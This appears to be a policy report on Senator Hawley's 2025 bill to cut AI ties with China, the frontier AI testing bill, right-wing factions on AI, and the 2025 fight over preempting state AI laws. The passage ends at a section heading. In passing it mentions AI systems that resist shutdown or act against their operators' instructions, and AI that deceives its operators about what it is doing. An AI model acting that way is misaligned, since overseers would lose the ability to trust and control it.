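# The populist right, AI decoupling from China and mandatory testing of frontier AI

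## The senators, the movement and the three motives

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced several bills on artificial intelligence in 2025, including one aimed at China and one at domestic AI developers. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321, the "decoupling bill"), introduced on 29 January, would decouple the United States from China in AI, which means deliberately ending trade, investment and research ties in that field. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938, the "testing bill") on 29 September. It would require federal testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

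One senator's name is on both bills, which proves only that one politician can hold both aims. The bills are separate and went to different committees, and a senator can support either without the other. Three motives lie behind them: hostility to China, hostility to "Big Tech" (the largest American technology companies) and fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Politicians with these motives may form a lasting coalition or may merely share some opponents.

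### Hawley, Blumenthal and the 2023 framework

Hawley entered the Senate in January 2019 and criticized China and Big Tech from the start. In *Sen. Josh Hawley*, a Roll Call interview from that year, he argued that any company signing a technology transfer agreement with China was in effect helping the Chinese military. Asked about breaking up Google, Facebook and Amazon, he said he did not know whether it was right but that it "ought to be on the table".

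In November 2019 Hawley led a hearing on data and China where he called Apple and TikTok "two sides of the same coin", Brody and Stoller reported in *Apple, TikTok faulted by US Republican senator over China ties* (2019). TikTok was a Chinese platform in the American market, while Apple was an American company operating in China. His next bill, described in *Senator Hawley Introduces Bill to Address National Security Concerns* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019), would have barred American companies from storing data in China or sending user data and encryption keys there. It would also have limited what data Chinese companies could collect in the United States. Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas cosponsored it. A hearing in March 2020 was titled "Dangerous Partners: Big Tech and Beijing", and in 2021 Hawley published the book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*.

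The two hostilities were easy to combine in all these cases because each involved an American company handing something valuable to China for profit, so stopping the deal punished both parties. A rule that burdens American AI companies but not Chinese ones is harder to reconcile with both hostilities, and Hawley did not have to face that problem until he turned to AI.

He did so in 2023, when Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law and Hawley was its ranking minority member. In May they questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In June, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) set out Hawley's own five principles: a right to sue over harm from AI models, protection of personal data, age limits, a block on AI technology moving to or from China, and licences for companies working on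 generative AI. Hawley was thus proposing a China ban and a licensing system together two years before the bills, though catastrophe was not prominent in his list. At a July hearing with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, he gave his priorities as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

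On 8 September 2023 the two senators announced a joint framework, an outline for legislation with no legal force. Under the text published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. Individuals could sue over harms, and AI companies could not claim immunity under Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

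The joint text was milder on China than Hawley's June list. It called for export controls, sanctions and other limits on transfers to China, Russia and other adversaries, but left out his ban on imports. The decoupling bill brought back that ban, and the testing bill brought back testing before deployment.

The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* welcomed the licensing plan on safety grounds and quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who also praised the framework. Smith's praise is a reason for caution when Hawley presents such rules as a blow against Big Tech, since a large company can usually bear the cost of a licence more easily than a small rival. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the licensing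 system.

### The populist right and its opponents

The populist right is the wing of the American right that claims to speak for working people against elites, including large technology companies. Its loudest voice on AI is Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief White House strategist and now the host of *War Room*. In Mitchell's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (2026), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, Bannon argued that AI was closing off the entry-level jobs that people in their twenties need, and that Trump was losing young voters as a result. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, also warned in 2025 that job losses could spread poverty and that data centres could damage water supplies, according to Evotek's *Trump's AI Ambition Sparks Deep Division Among MAGA Conservatives*.

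The group has few senators. Its best-known member besides Hawley is Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who sponsored a "Trump America AI Act" that would set one federal rulebook with protections for children and creative workers. She told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it, so she is less clearly a rebel than Hawley. She is also leaving the Senate to become governor of Tennessee in January, having won the election in November 2026, as Skinner noted in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026).

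Technology investors and their allies in government oppose them. David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's AI "czar" until 2026. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign. The firm later backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that campaigns against strict AI rules. UnHerd (2025) reported that Andreessen dismisses the idea of AI killing humanity as a "category error".

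Senator Ted Cruz of Texas usually appears on this side too. According to UnHerd, he said on his podcast that if killer robots had to exist, he would rather have American ones than Chinese ones. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* instead puts him among the moderates who try to balance competing interests. Any populist bill needs votes from this group, which includes most elected Republicans and sides with the technology investors more often than not.

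### Three motives

Each motive combines a harm, a culprit and a remedy.

| Motive | Harm feared | Party blamed | Remedy wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to China | China uses American technology, money and data to overtake the United States | The Chinese Communist Party, and American companies that deal with it | Export controls; bans on trade, investment and joint research |
| Hostility to Big Tech | Lost jobs, harm to children, misuse of personal data, private power that voters cannot check | Large technology companies, their investors and their friends in government | Lawsuits, licences, protections for children and workers, antitrust action |
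| Fear of catastrophic risk | Mass death or lasting loss of human control | Developers of frontier AI in any country, and the race between them | Compulsory testing, power to stop a dangerous system, bans, international agreements |

Hostility to China needs the most care, because it supports two nearly opposite domestic policies. Hawley wants to deny China American support for its AI. When he introduced the decoupling bill, he argued that every dollar flowing into Chinese AI would eventually work against the United States (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025). Those who want to win an AI race against China instead see safety rules as a handicap. At a hearing that Hawley chaired in September 2026, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China (Roll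 Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Ernst and Hawley are both China hawks, meaning they treat China as the main threat to the United States, but a vote on testing could still divide them.

Fear of catastrophe conflicts with the race version. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes their policy implications as "in direct conflict", since the first leads to slowing down and cooperating with other countries, and the second to speeding up alone. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, took the cooperative approach in April 2026 by bringing American and Chinese researchers together to discuss what they called an existential threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals" to tell Americans how to regulate AI, according to Responsible Statecraft. Many China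 hawks would call talks with Beijing a surrender, but such talks are a sensible precaution for someone whose main fear is loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' instructions or resists shutdown.

One person can have all three motives. Bannon talks about jobs, attacks the sale of chips to China and has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) shows Sanders blaming "Big Tech oligarchs" while warning about the future of humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Such a coalition would be difficult, though. When Sanders and Bannon prepared to share a stage that September, Javaid and Huo, in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon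 call for curbs on AI* (2026), judged the two men's actual proposals to be far apart.

### Four camps around the president

Mitchell's article of January 2026 gives the fullest account of how the right itself sees the dispute. It describes four coalitions competing for Trump's attention:

- The accelerationists, with Andreessen and Sacks as their leading figures, want AI development to go as fast as possible with few rules.
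- The populists, with Bannon, want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing.
- The national security camp worries about Chinese influence and about Big Tech serving Chinese interests. Mitchell cites Hawley's China legislation here, along with the camp's clash with the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips to China.
- The pro-family camp worries about chatbots that encourage suicide, about sexual deepfakes and more broadly about human dignity. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies speaks for it.

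Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the last three camps had allied against the accelerationists and represented "80% plus" of Trump's base, but he offered no poll for the figure. Most of the people Mitchell quotes by name are critics of the accelerationists, and Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to her, so the evidence that the camps are united comes largely from one side. Even that side is not fully united. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wanted to hold Big Tech accountable but also warned against regulating so much that the country loses to China.

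No camp in this account is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. Joe Allen, who wrote a book against transhumanism, comes closest, but he talks to Mitchell about job losses, children and users whom chatbots drive into psychosis. The American Conservative later divided the right into sceptics, techno-optimists and a large undecided middle. None of these groups was defined by concern about catastrophic risk either, though the magazine mentioned the danger of a lone individual building a weapon of mass destruction. It also found that views on chip exports did not follow these divisions. Sacks favoured selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while think tanks otherwise friendly to AI opposed it.

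So Republicans who vote for testing frontier AI will probably do so for another reason: they distrust the companies, worry about children, or believe that a dangerous model is a security problem. Their support is real, but they may withdraw it when the debate moves to other issues.

### How a Senate bill moves

Any senator can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee responsible for its main subject. Other senators can cosponsor it at introduction or later. The committee's chair, a member of the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to call a vote on sending the bill to the full Senate. The majority leader then largely controls which bills reach the floor. That is why Hawley and Blumenthal spent September 2026 pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

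Senators can prolong floor debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 vote to end it, after which a simple majority can pass the bill. On 30 September 2026, a bill on the energy costs of data centres stalled in the Senate on a vote of 57 to 43, although it had passed the House with wide support from both parties (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026). To become law, a bill must also pass the House with the same text, and either the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

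The Senate can pass unopposed bills faster by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. One Republican blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, this way, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Sponsors can also add a bill to a larger one that Congress has to pass. Hawley's ban on TikTok on government devices became law that way in December 2022, as part of a spending act.

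A bill's failure to leave committee is weak evidence that senators disliked it, because most bills never do. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills every two years, hearing and floor time are scarce, and committee chairs are not required to act. Some sponsors introduce a bill to state a position and do not expect a vote. Any bill that has not become law lapses when the two-year Congress ends, which for the decoupling bill and the testing bill is the beginning of January 2027.

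Cosponsor lists are better evidence, within limits. A cosponsor has publicly accepted a particular text, and a list with names from both parties shows some reach. But signing commits a senator to little, and a senator can sign knowing that no vote will come. A short list may mean that colleagues refused, or that the sponsor hardly asked. Support for one bill is also weak evidence of support for another. Hawley's GUARD Act, on AI chatbots that target minors, had Blumenthal and the Alabama Republican Katie Britt among its first cosponsors, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*. Britt's support for that bill doesn't show whether she would support nuclear-style testing of frontier models.

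Republicans held 53 Senate seats before the November 2026 election, and Democrats and their allies held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026). Even with every Democrat in favour, the testing bill would have needed 13 Republican votes to reach 60. Democrats gained seven seats in the election, giving them a majority in the Congress that opens in January 2027. With 54 seats, they would need six Republican votes, though two races were still too close to call the day after the election.

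### What "stable" means

A coalition of these groups is stable if its members keep voting together in three situations.

Senators who agree on protecting children from chatbots would also have to vote together on testing frontier models or on cutting ties with China, issues on which some of them have less to gain.

Another is an objection from their own president, who for the Republicans is Trump. He has urged restraint on regulation so that the country can compete with China. A Republican who votes for AI rules while the White House is silent loses nothing by doing so.

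The last is success. If the China hawks win a complete ban on chip sales and then lose interest in testing, the arrangement was vote trading, in which each group supports the other's measure only in return for support of its own.

Stopping a bill is much easier for a group than passing one, as the Senate's removal of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 illustrates. A coalition can defeat a measure even if its members don't agree on an alternative, and when the threshold is 60 votes, 41 senators are enough to block it.

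## The January 2025 bill to cut AI ties with China

### DeepSeek and Hawley's reasons

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025, nine days before Hawley introduced the decoupling bill. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before answering, whereas earlier models replied in a single pass. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, the previous September. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare (Gupta and Reddie, 2025), put R1 on a par with o1. DeepSeek claimed to have matched o1 with weaker chips and a fraction of OpenAI's budget. American officials were reportedly checking whether DeepSeek had better chips than it admitted, and OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had exploited the outputs of OpenAI's models.

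DeepSeek also gave R1 away as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the model on their own computers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described each stage of training, including a later one meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. American developers could therefore study DeepSeek's methods as well as use its model.

Investors panicked, and shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17%, wiping out roughly $600 billion in value (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek spurs brutal rout of tech stocks, crisis for U.S. AI companies*). Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call", and Hawley's bill was the first to respond directly to it, according to MeriTalk (2025).

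In his press release, Hawley called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model". He wanted to cut China off from American ingenuity and end what he saw as an American subsidy for Chinese innovation (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). On social media the same day, he asked why the country was letting "American tech giants like Microsoft" help China develop AI (post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face $1M Fine or 20 Years in Prison*). He had attacked Apple on similar grounds in 2019. His proposal for a China ban also predated DeepSeek and was among his principles of June 2023. He did not mention catastrophic risk in either the press release or the post.

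Five days later Hawley made a narrower demand with a Democrat, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. They wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, calling DeepSeek "an export control failure". According to The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025), they argued that corporate lobbying had created the loopholes through which Nvidia sold DeepSeek its chips. They wanted Lutnick to hire senior staff with no industry ties for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Warren was willing to blame both China and an American technology company, but she did not cosponsor the decoupling bill.

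### What the bill would ban

Hawley's press release summarized the bill in three bullet points, on trade, research and investment. The bill itself, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is broader than his summary in some places and narrower in others.

The trade ban would start 180 days after the bill became law. Nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced" in China, or export such technology there. The ban would also cover "reexport" (sending an item on to China from a third country) and "in-country transfer" (a change of user or use inside China). The commerce secretary would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

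The research ban would apply as soon as the bill became law. It would bar any "United States person" from intentionally carrying out AI research or development in China. It would also bar them from doing so anywhere else for, on behalf of or "in collaboration with" a Chinese "entity of concern", or a Chinese national working for one. United States persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and universities, and any company they control.

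The bill defines "entity of concern" by category and contains no blacklist. The term covers the Chinese government, the Communist Party, the army, and every university and research laboratory organized under Chinese law, from provincial teachers' colleges to weapons laboratories. It also covers every company that has its legal home, headquarters, main business or main stock listing in China. The bill counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

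The bill would also ban the transfer of "information relating to research" on AI "directly to or from" China or an entity of concern, so an American could break the ban by receiving research from a Chinese laboratory or by sending research there. This ban too would apply immediately.

The investment ban is the narrowest. One year after enactment, a United States person could no longer knowingly hold or manage an interest in certain Chinese companies, or lend to them. The company would have to meet two conditions. It must do AI research or make products that incorporate it, and it must also do at least one of the following:

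- assist China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which the bill defines as using civilian resources and expertise for military purposes;
- assist in developing surveillance capabilities;
- be "implicated in human rights abuses".

Hawley's press release left out the second condition and described a general ban on investing in Chinese AI development. He began his statement that day by talking about the dollars flowing into Chinese AI, but the bill would restrict investors much less than researchers.

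### Penalties

| Ban | Start | Mental state required | Highest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 180 days after enactment | Wilful, for criminal penalties only | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison; civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the transaction's value |
| Research and transfer of information | On enactment | Intentional | $100 million fine for companies and universities, $1 million for individuals; loss of federal grants and contracts; triple damages |
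| Investment | One year after enactment | Knowing; wilful for criminal penalties | $1 million fine and 20 years in prison; civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the transaction's value |

Violating the bill's trade ban would carry the penalties in existing export control law. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty doesn't require wilfulness, and its upper limit is the larger of the two amounts in the table. The Commerce Department could also take away a violator's right to export controlled goods. Violating the investment ban would instead carry the penalties in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. OpenJurist lists very similar maximum penalties for that law.

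The bill has its own penalties for research and transfers. Besides the fines, violators would forfeit any licence, contract, grant or public benefit from any federal agency, and could receive no federal grants or loans for five years. The government could also sue for a further civil fine of the same size, punitive damages, and three times its losses and legal costs. The government would probably struggle to prove its losses from a scientific paper, so the main threat to most universities would be losing federal money. The bill makes that forfeiture mandatory, however small the offence.

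Press reports mixed up these two sets of penalties. IBTimes UK and TechInformed (2025) both said that importing a Chinese model could bring 20 years in prison or, for a company, a $100 million fine. The bill sets the prison term for violating the trade and investment bans, and the $100 million fine for violating the research and transfer bans, which carry no prison term.

However, the bill would add violations of those two bans to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, and a non-citizen convicted of one can be deported. A permanent resident could therefore face deportation for a joint research project, even though they could not be sent to prison for it.

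### How broad the definitions are

The bill extends the definition of AI in a 2018 defence act. The last clause covers any automated "system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, help with decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. Read literally, that includes spreadsheets, parking meters and digital thermostats.

The definition of "technology" is almost as wide. It covers semiconductors, memory, hard drives, operating systems, cloud services, and any other hardware, software or component made "to function" AI. AI technology means anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. If nearly all software is AI, an ordinary laptop is hardware made to run AI, and the import ban would cover every laptop made in China. Hawley almost certainly did not intend this, and a court would look for a narrower reading, but importers would have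 to guess what that reading would be.

The bill also shows signs of haste. It refers to a "tenor processing unit", evidently meaning a tensor processing unit, a type of AI chip. The investment ban depends on the term "Chinese entity of concern", but the list the bill cites for its meaning defines only "entity of concern". A committee could quickly correct these errors. The broad definition of AI would be harder to fix, because narrowing it would require Hawley to decide which exchanges with China to allow.

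### A download, a paper and a shareholding

Three invented cases show how the bans would work.

**A company downloads a Chinese model.** A software company in Ohio downloads R1's weights from DeepSeek's page 200 days after the bill becomes law, to build a customer service tool. The weights are software that could contribute to AI capabilities, and a Chinese company developed them, so the import ban covers them if downloading counts as "importation". The bill defines export but not importation. A court would probably count the download, because the bill bans imports of intellectual property, which mostly travels electronically. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* read the bill the same way.

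An engineer who knew about the ban could go to prison. An engineer who had never heard of it would have a good defence to the criminal charge, because "wilfully" usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The company could still owe up to $300,000. The transfer ban might also apply, if the weights count as research information that came "directly" from DeepSeek. The download would then be unlawful from the first day, with a possible fine of $100 million.

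Companies could easily get around the import ban. It doesn't cover possession or use, so a company that downloaded R1 before the deadline could keep running it. Another could copy the file from an American server that already had it, without importing anything. The bill also treats the weights the same as DeepSeek's app, although the privacy risk is quite different. The app sends what users type to DeepSeek, while a model running on a company's own computers need not send any data out.

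The bill would bar an American professor from working with a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing to test methods for detecting deceptive AI, meaning systems that give their operators false information about what they are doing. Tsinghua is a university organized under Chinese law, which makes it an entity of concern, and the researcher is a Chinese national who works for it. The project is a systematic study, so it meets the bill's definition of research. The professor would break the research ban by starting work and the transfer ban by emailing the first results.

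The professor could owe $1 million, plus another $1 million in a civil suit, and would lose existing federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for five years. The university would also be liable if it intentionally helped, for instance by approving the project and providing the computers.

The paper's focus on safety would make no difference, because the bill has no exception for safety research, unclassified work or projects that would benefit the United States more than China. The bill also allows no waiver from the research ban, although the attorney general would write rules to enforce it. Someone who fears losing control of AI has good reason to want Chinese developers to be able to detect deception in their own systems, and this part of the bill conflicts with that concern.

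A pension fund might hold shares in two Shenzhen companies, one that makes translation software and one that sells face recognition cameras to the police. Both do AI research, so both meet the first condition of the investment ban. The camera company also assists in developing surveillance capabilities, so the fund would have to sell its shares in that company within a year. It could not keep its exposure through an offshore holding company or a contract that tracks the share price, since the bill counts both as interests.

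The fund could keep its shares in the translation company unless that company also helped the armed forces or was implicated in abuses. Whether it did or was might be hard to establish. Military-civil fusion includes "improvements in logistics", so a strict official might conclude that most large Chinese technology companies assist it in some way. The bill gives the president emergency powers to carry out the ban. The president could use them to publish a list, but the bill doesn't require one.

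So an American linguist would face a million-dollar fine for writing a paper with the translation company's engineers, even though an American investor could legally own part of the company.

### Whether publishing counts as a transfer

AI researchers usually post their papers and code online, where people in China can read them. Whether the bill would ban this depends on two provisions.

The transfer ban mostly concerns information that goes "directly" to China or to an entity of concern. Ordinary publication is probably lawful under this ban, because a paper posted for the whole world has no particular recipient. But some clauses lack the word "directly". One bans transfers "within" China, which could cover a talk at a conference in Shanghai. Another bans transfers "for" an entity of concern, which could cover an article written for a Chinese university's journal.

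The export ban is harder to interpret because the decoupling bill does not repeat the exemptions that explicitly protect publication under current export rules. *Published*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), exempts unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain, including through a public website. It also exempts sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author for publication. A neighbouring rule, BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them.

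The bill may indirectly cover published AI technology. It takes its definition of "export" from the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, where the word refers to an item "subject to controls" under existing law. Published material is generally not subject to those controls, so posting it would not be an export. But a court could also conclude that the bill creates a new control covering all AI technology, including technology the old rules didn't cover. The first reading fits the borrowed definition better, but the second fits Hawley's purpose better, because under the first the bill would add little to existing export controls.

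Neither reading helps the professor in the example. Emailing a draft to Tsinghua is a direct transfer to an entity of concern, and the co-author exemption is part of the export rules, which do not govern the bill's research provisions.

### Gupta and Reddie's objections

The fullest criticism of the bill came from Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, two Berkeley researchers who argued that it would damage American AI more than Chinese AI. Both accept that China's military use of AI is a legitimate concern. Gupta also works for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and Reddie founded a laboratory that studies security risks.

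They objected first to the bill's definition of AI, which in their reading covers "all software in existence", and then to its effect on open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. They measured how many lines of code American, Chinese and European organizations contributed each day to widely used AI projects. Chinese engineers had helped to write PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and vLLM, which runs language models efficiently. American companies build their proprietary systems on top of such code, and the bill sets no level of Chinese contribution below which a project counts as American. Companies would also struggle to find out how much of the code they use came from Chinese contributors. The government has required inventories of software components since 2021, but the two researchers reported that agencies and businesses still have trouble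 tracing where their code comes from.

They took a strict view of exports, under which an American who publishes code has exported it if a Chinese university downloads it. A large corporation could afford to screen everyone who downloads its software, but a start-up or a university laboratory could not. They also warned that the bill would overturn NSDD-189, a presidential directive that has long kept fundamental research free of export restrictions.

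They reported that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while only 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author. The research ban would therefore affect nearly a fifth of American AI publications and a smaller share of China's. Both percentages include the same joint papers, so they differ simply because China publishes almost twice as many papers. They were wrong to infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse, because the figures don't show who approached whom.

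Gupta and Reddie also overstated two points. The bill punishes only what people do after it becomes law, though they feared that past joint work would become "retroactively" suspect. The research ban would end research at American companies' laboratories in China, such as Microsoft Research Asia, because it forbids American companies to do AI research anywhere in China, and it would take effect immediately. Gupta and Reddie attributed this to the investment ban, which they described as a blanket one, but its second condition means it would not end the research by itself. Hawley is angry at Microsoft, but closing its laboratory would also stop a flow of ideas to the United States. Gupta and Reddie point to the Swin Transformer, an award-winning image recognition model developed at the laboratory.

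The bill also creates a difficulty for Chinese students and their American supervisors. A student from Beijing who works in a Berkeley laboratory is normally working for Berkeley, which the bill allows. But many doctoral students are still finishing projects with their old universities, and an American supervisor who helped with one would be collaborating with someone who works on behalf of an entity of concern. Gupta and Reddie thought this risk might lead talented students to avoid American universities.

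Finally, they doubted that anyone could enforce the bill. The Justice and Commerce departments have only small teams in the main technology centres, the government lacks AI specialists, and the administration was cutting staff. Other critics objected on principle. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, told 404 Media that the bill was an attack on "the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China.

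### What a supporter could reply

A supporter could concede that the definitions are too broad and point out that Congress rarely passes a bill as introduced. The Commerce Department would also have to write rules before the trade ban began, and the bill mentions licences, so the department could presumably permit harmless transactions such as using PyTorch. Someone who imported Chinese code without realizing it would not have acted wilfully. These answers are reasonable for the trade ban but weaker for the research ban, which would take effect before any rules existed and does not mention licences.

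The better reply uses an observation by two of the critics, Gupta and Reddie, who wrote that AI companies now turn fundamental research into products "in a matter of days". They concluded that controls on applied AI would also end basic research. But NSDD-189 exempts basic research on the assumption that it is far enough from any weapon or product to be shared safely. If that gap has shrunk to a few days, the exemption lets China have the product too. A supporter could add that controls on chips had not stopped DeepSeek, so the United States would have to restrict knowledge as well as hardware.

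China's behaviour gives this some support. Huawei is developing MindSpore, an alternative to PyTorch that works especially well with Huawei's chips. Gupta and Reddie present MindSpore as a loss to the United States, because the same engineers could have been improving PyTorch. A supporter would call it proof that China is already decoupling and that American openness won't prevent it.

The argument for the bill has a problem whether or not Americans may still publish openly. If they may, most of their research will reach China anyway, and the bill will mainly stop joint projects, from which the American partners also learn. If publication is restricted, the bill does keep knowledge from China, but only by ending the open exchange of results among American researchers. Supporters have to choose between these outcomes, and the bill's wording leaves the choice to the courts. The case is much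 stronger for research that companies already keep secret, because banning its transfer would do little harm to American science. A bill limited to that research would be closer to a trade secrets law than to a decoupling.

### No cosponsors

The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, probably because its main provisions would amend the federal criminal code. Hawley sits on that committee, but the bill has made no recorded progress there. LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists one sponsor, a Republican, and no amendments. In September 2026, Modern Action's page of the same title, which helps voters write to Congress, still listed the bill as waiting in committee with no vote scheduled.

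The bill had no cosponsors when Hawley introduced it, according to MeriTalk, and the American Institute of Physics still listed none in July 2026 in *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025). Hawley may not have tried hard to recruit any, but he found cosponsors for other bills. Cotton cosponsored his 2019 bill on data and China, and several senators joined his later bill on chatbots and children. Steve Bannon went on to demand a "hard decoupling," which the bill would have written into law, but none of the Senate's China hawks had signed on after eighteen months.

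Other members of Congress preferred narrower measures. On the day Hawley introduced his bill, the leaders of the House committee on China asked the White House to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which they said DeepSeek used. The House later added the SAFE Research Act, a measure on research ties with foreign adversaries, to its version of the annual defence bill. The Senate left it out of its version, and two associations of American universities complained that Congress had never properly debated it, as AIP reported.

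In May 2026 several members of Congress introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which would stop researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (Liang and Zhang, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, called the act's restrictions almost unprecedented since the Cold War. Hawley's bill would go further in AI, since it isn't limited to blacklisted partners and would apply even to a professor who paid for the work privately.

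## The 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

While the decoupling bill sat in committee, another AI measure reached a vote in Congress. Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years through preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The fight set Hawley and other populists against the technology industry and much of their own party.

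### A ban with no federal rule behind it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Congress has overridden state laws before to set a national standard, as it did for food labels in 1990, but the moratorium would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired a House task force on AI, told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Within months he was one of the moratorium's main backers in the House.

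Few companies had asked for a ban that went this far. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plans, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, but OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework, which OpenAI proposed making voluntary. A technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. By July it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Unlike these companies, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times.

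Ted Cruz raised the idea of a federal ban at a Senate hearing in May, and House Republicans wrote it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems, with a late exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties.

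The package was a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule keeps non-budgetary measures out of such bills. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants, and he had to revise it more than once.

| Version | Length | States affected |
|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | Ten years | All |
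| Senate, early June | Ten years | States seeking federal broadband grants, possibly including their shares of an existing $42.5 billion programme |
| Senate, late June | Ten years | States that took part of a new $500 million fund, which would also put their shares of the older money at risk |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, 29 June | Five years | The same states, with exemptions for some laws |

Obsolete noted that Montana and New York were due similar amounts of broadband money, but that the money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. Rural Republican states would have found the offer hardest to refuse, although conservatives often defended the ban as a restraint on California and New York.

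### Competition with China as an argument

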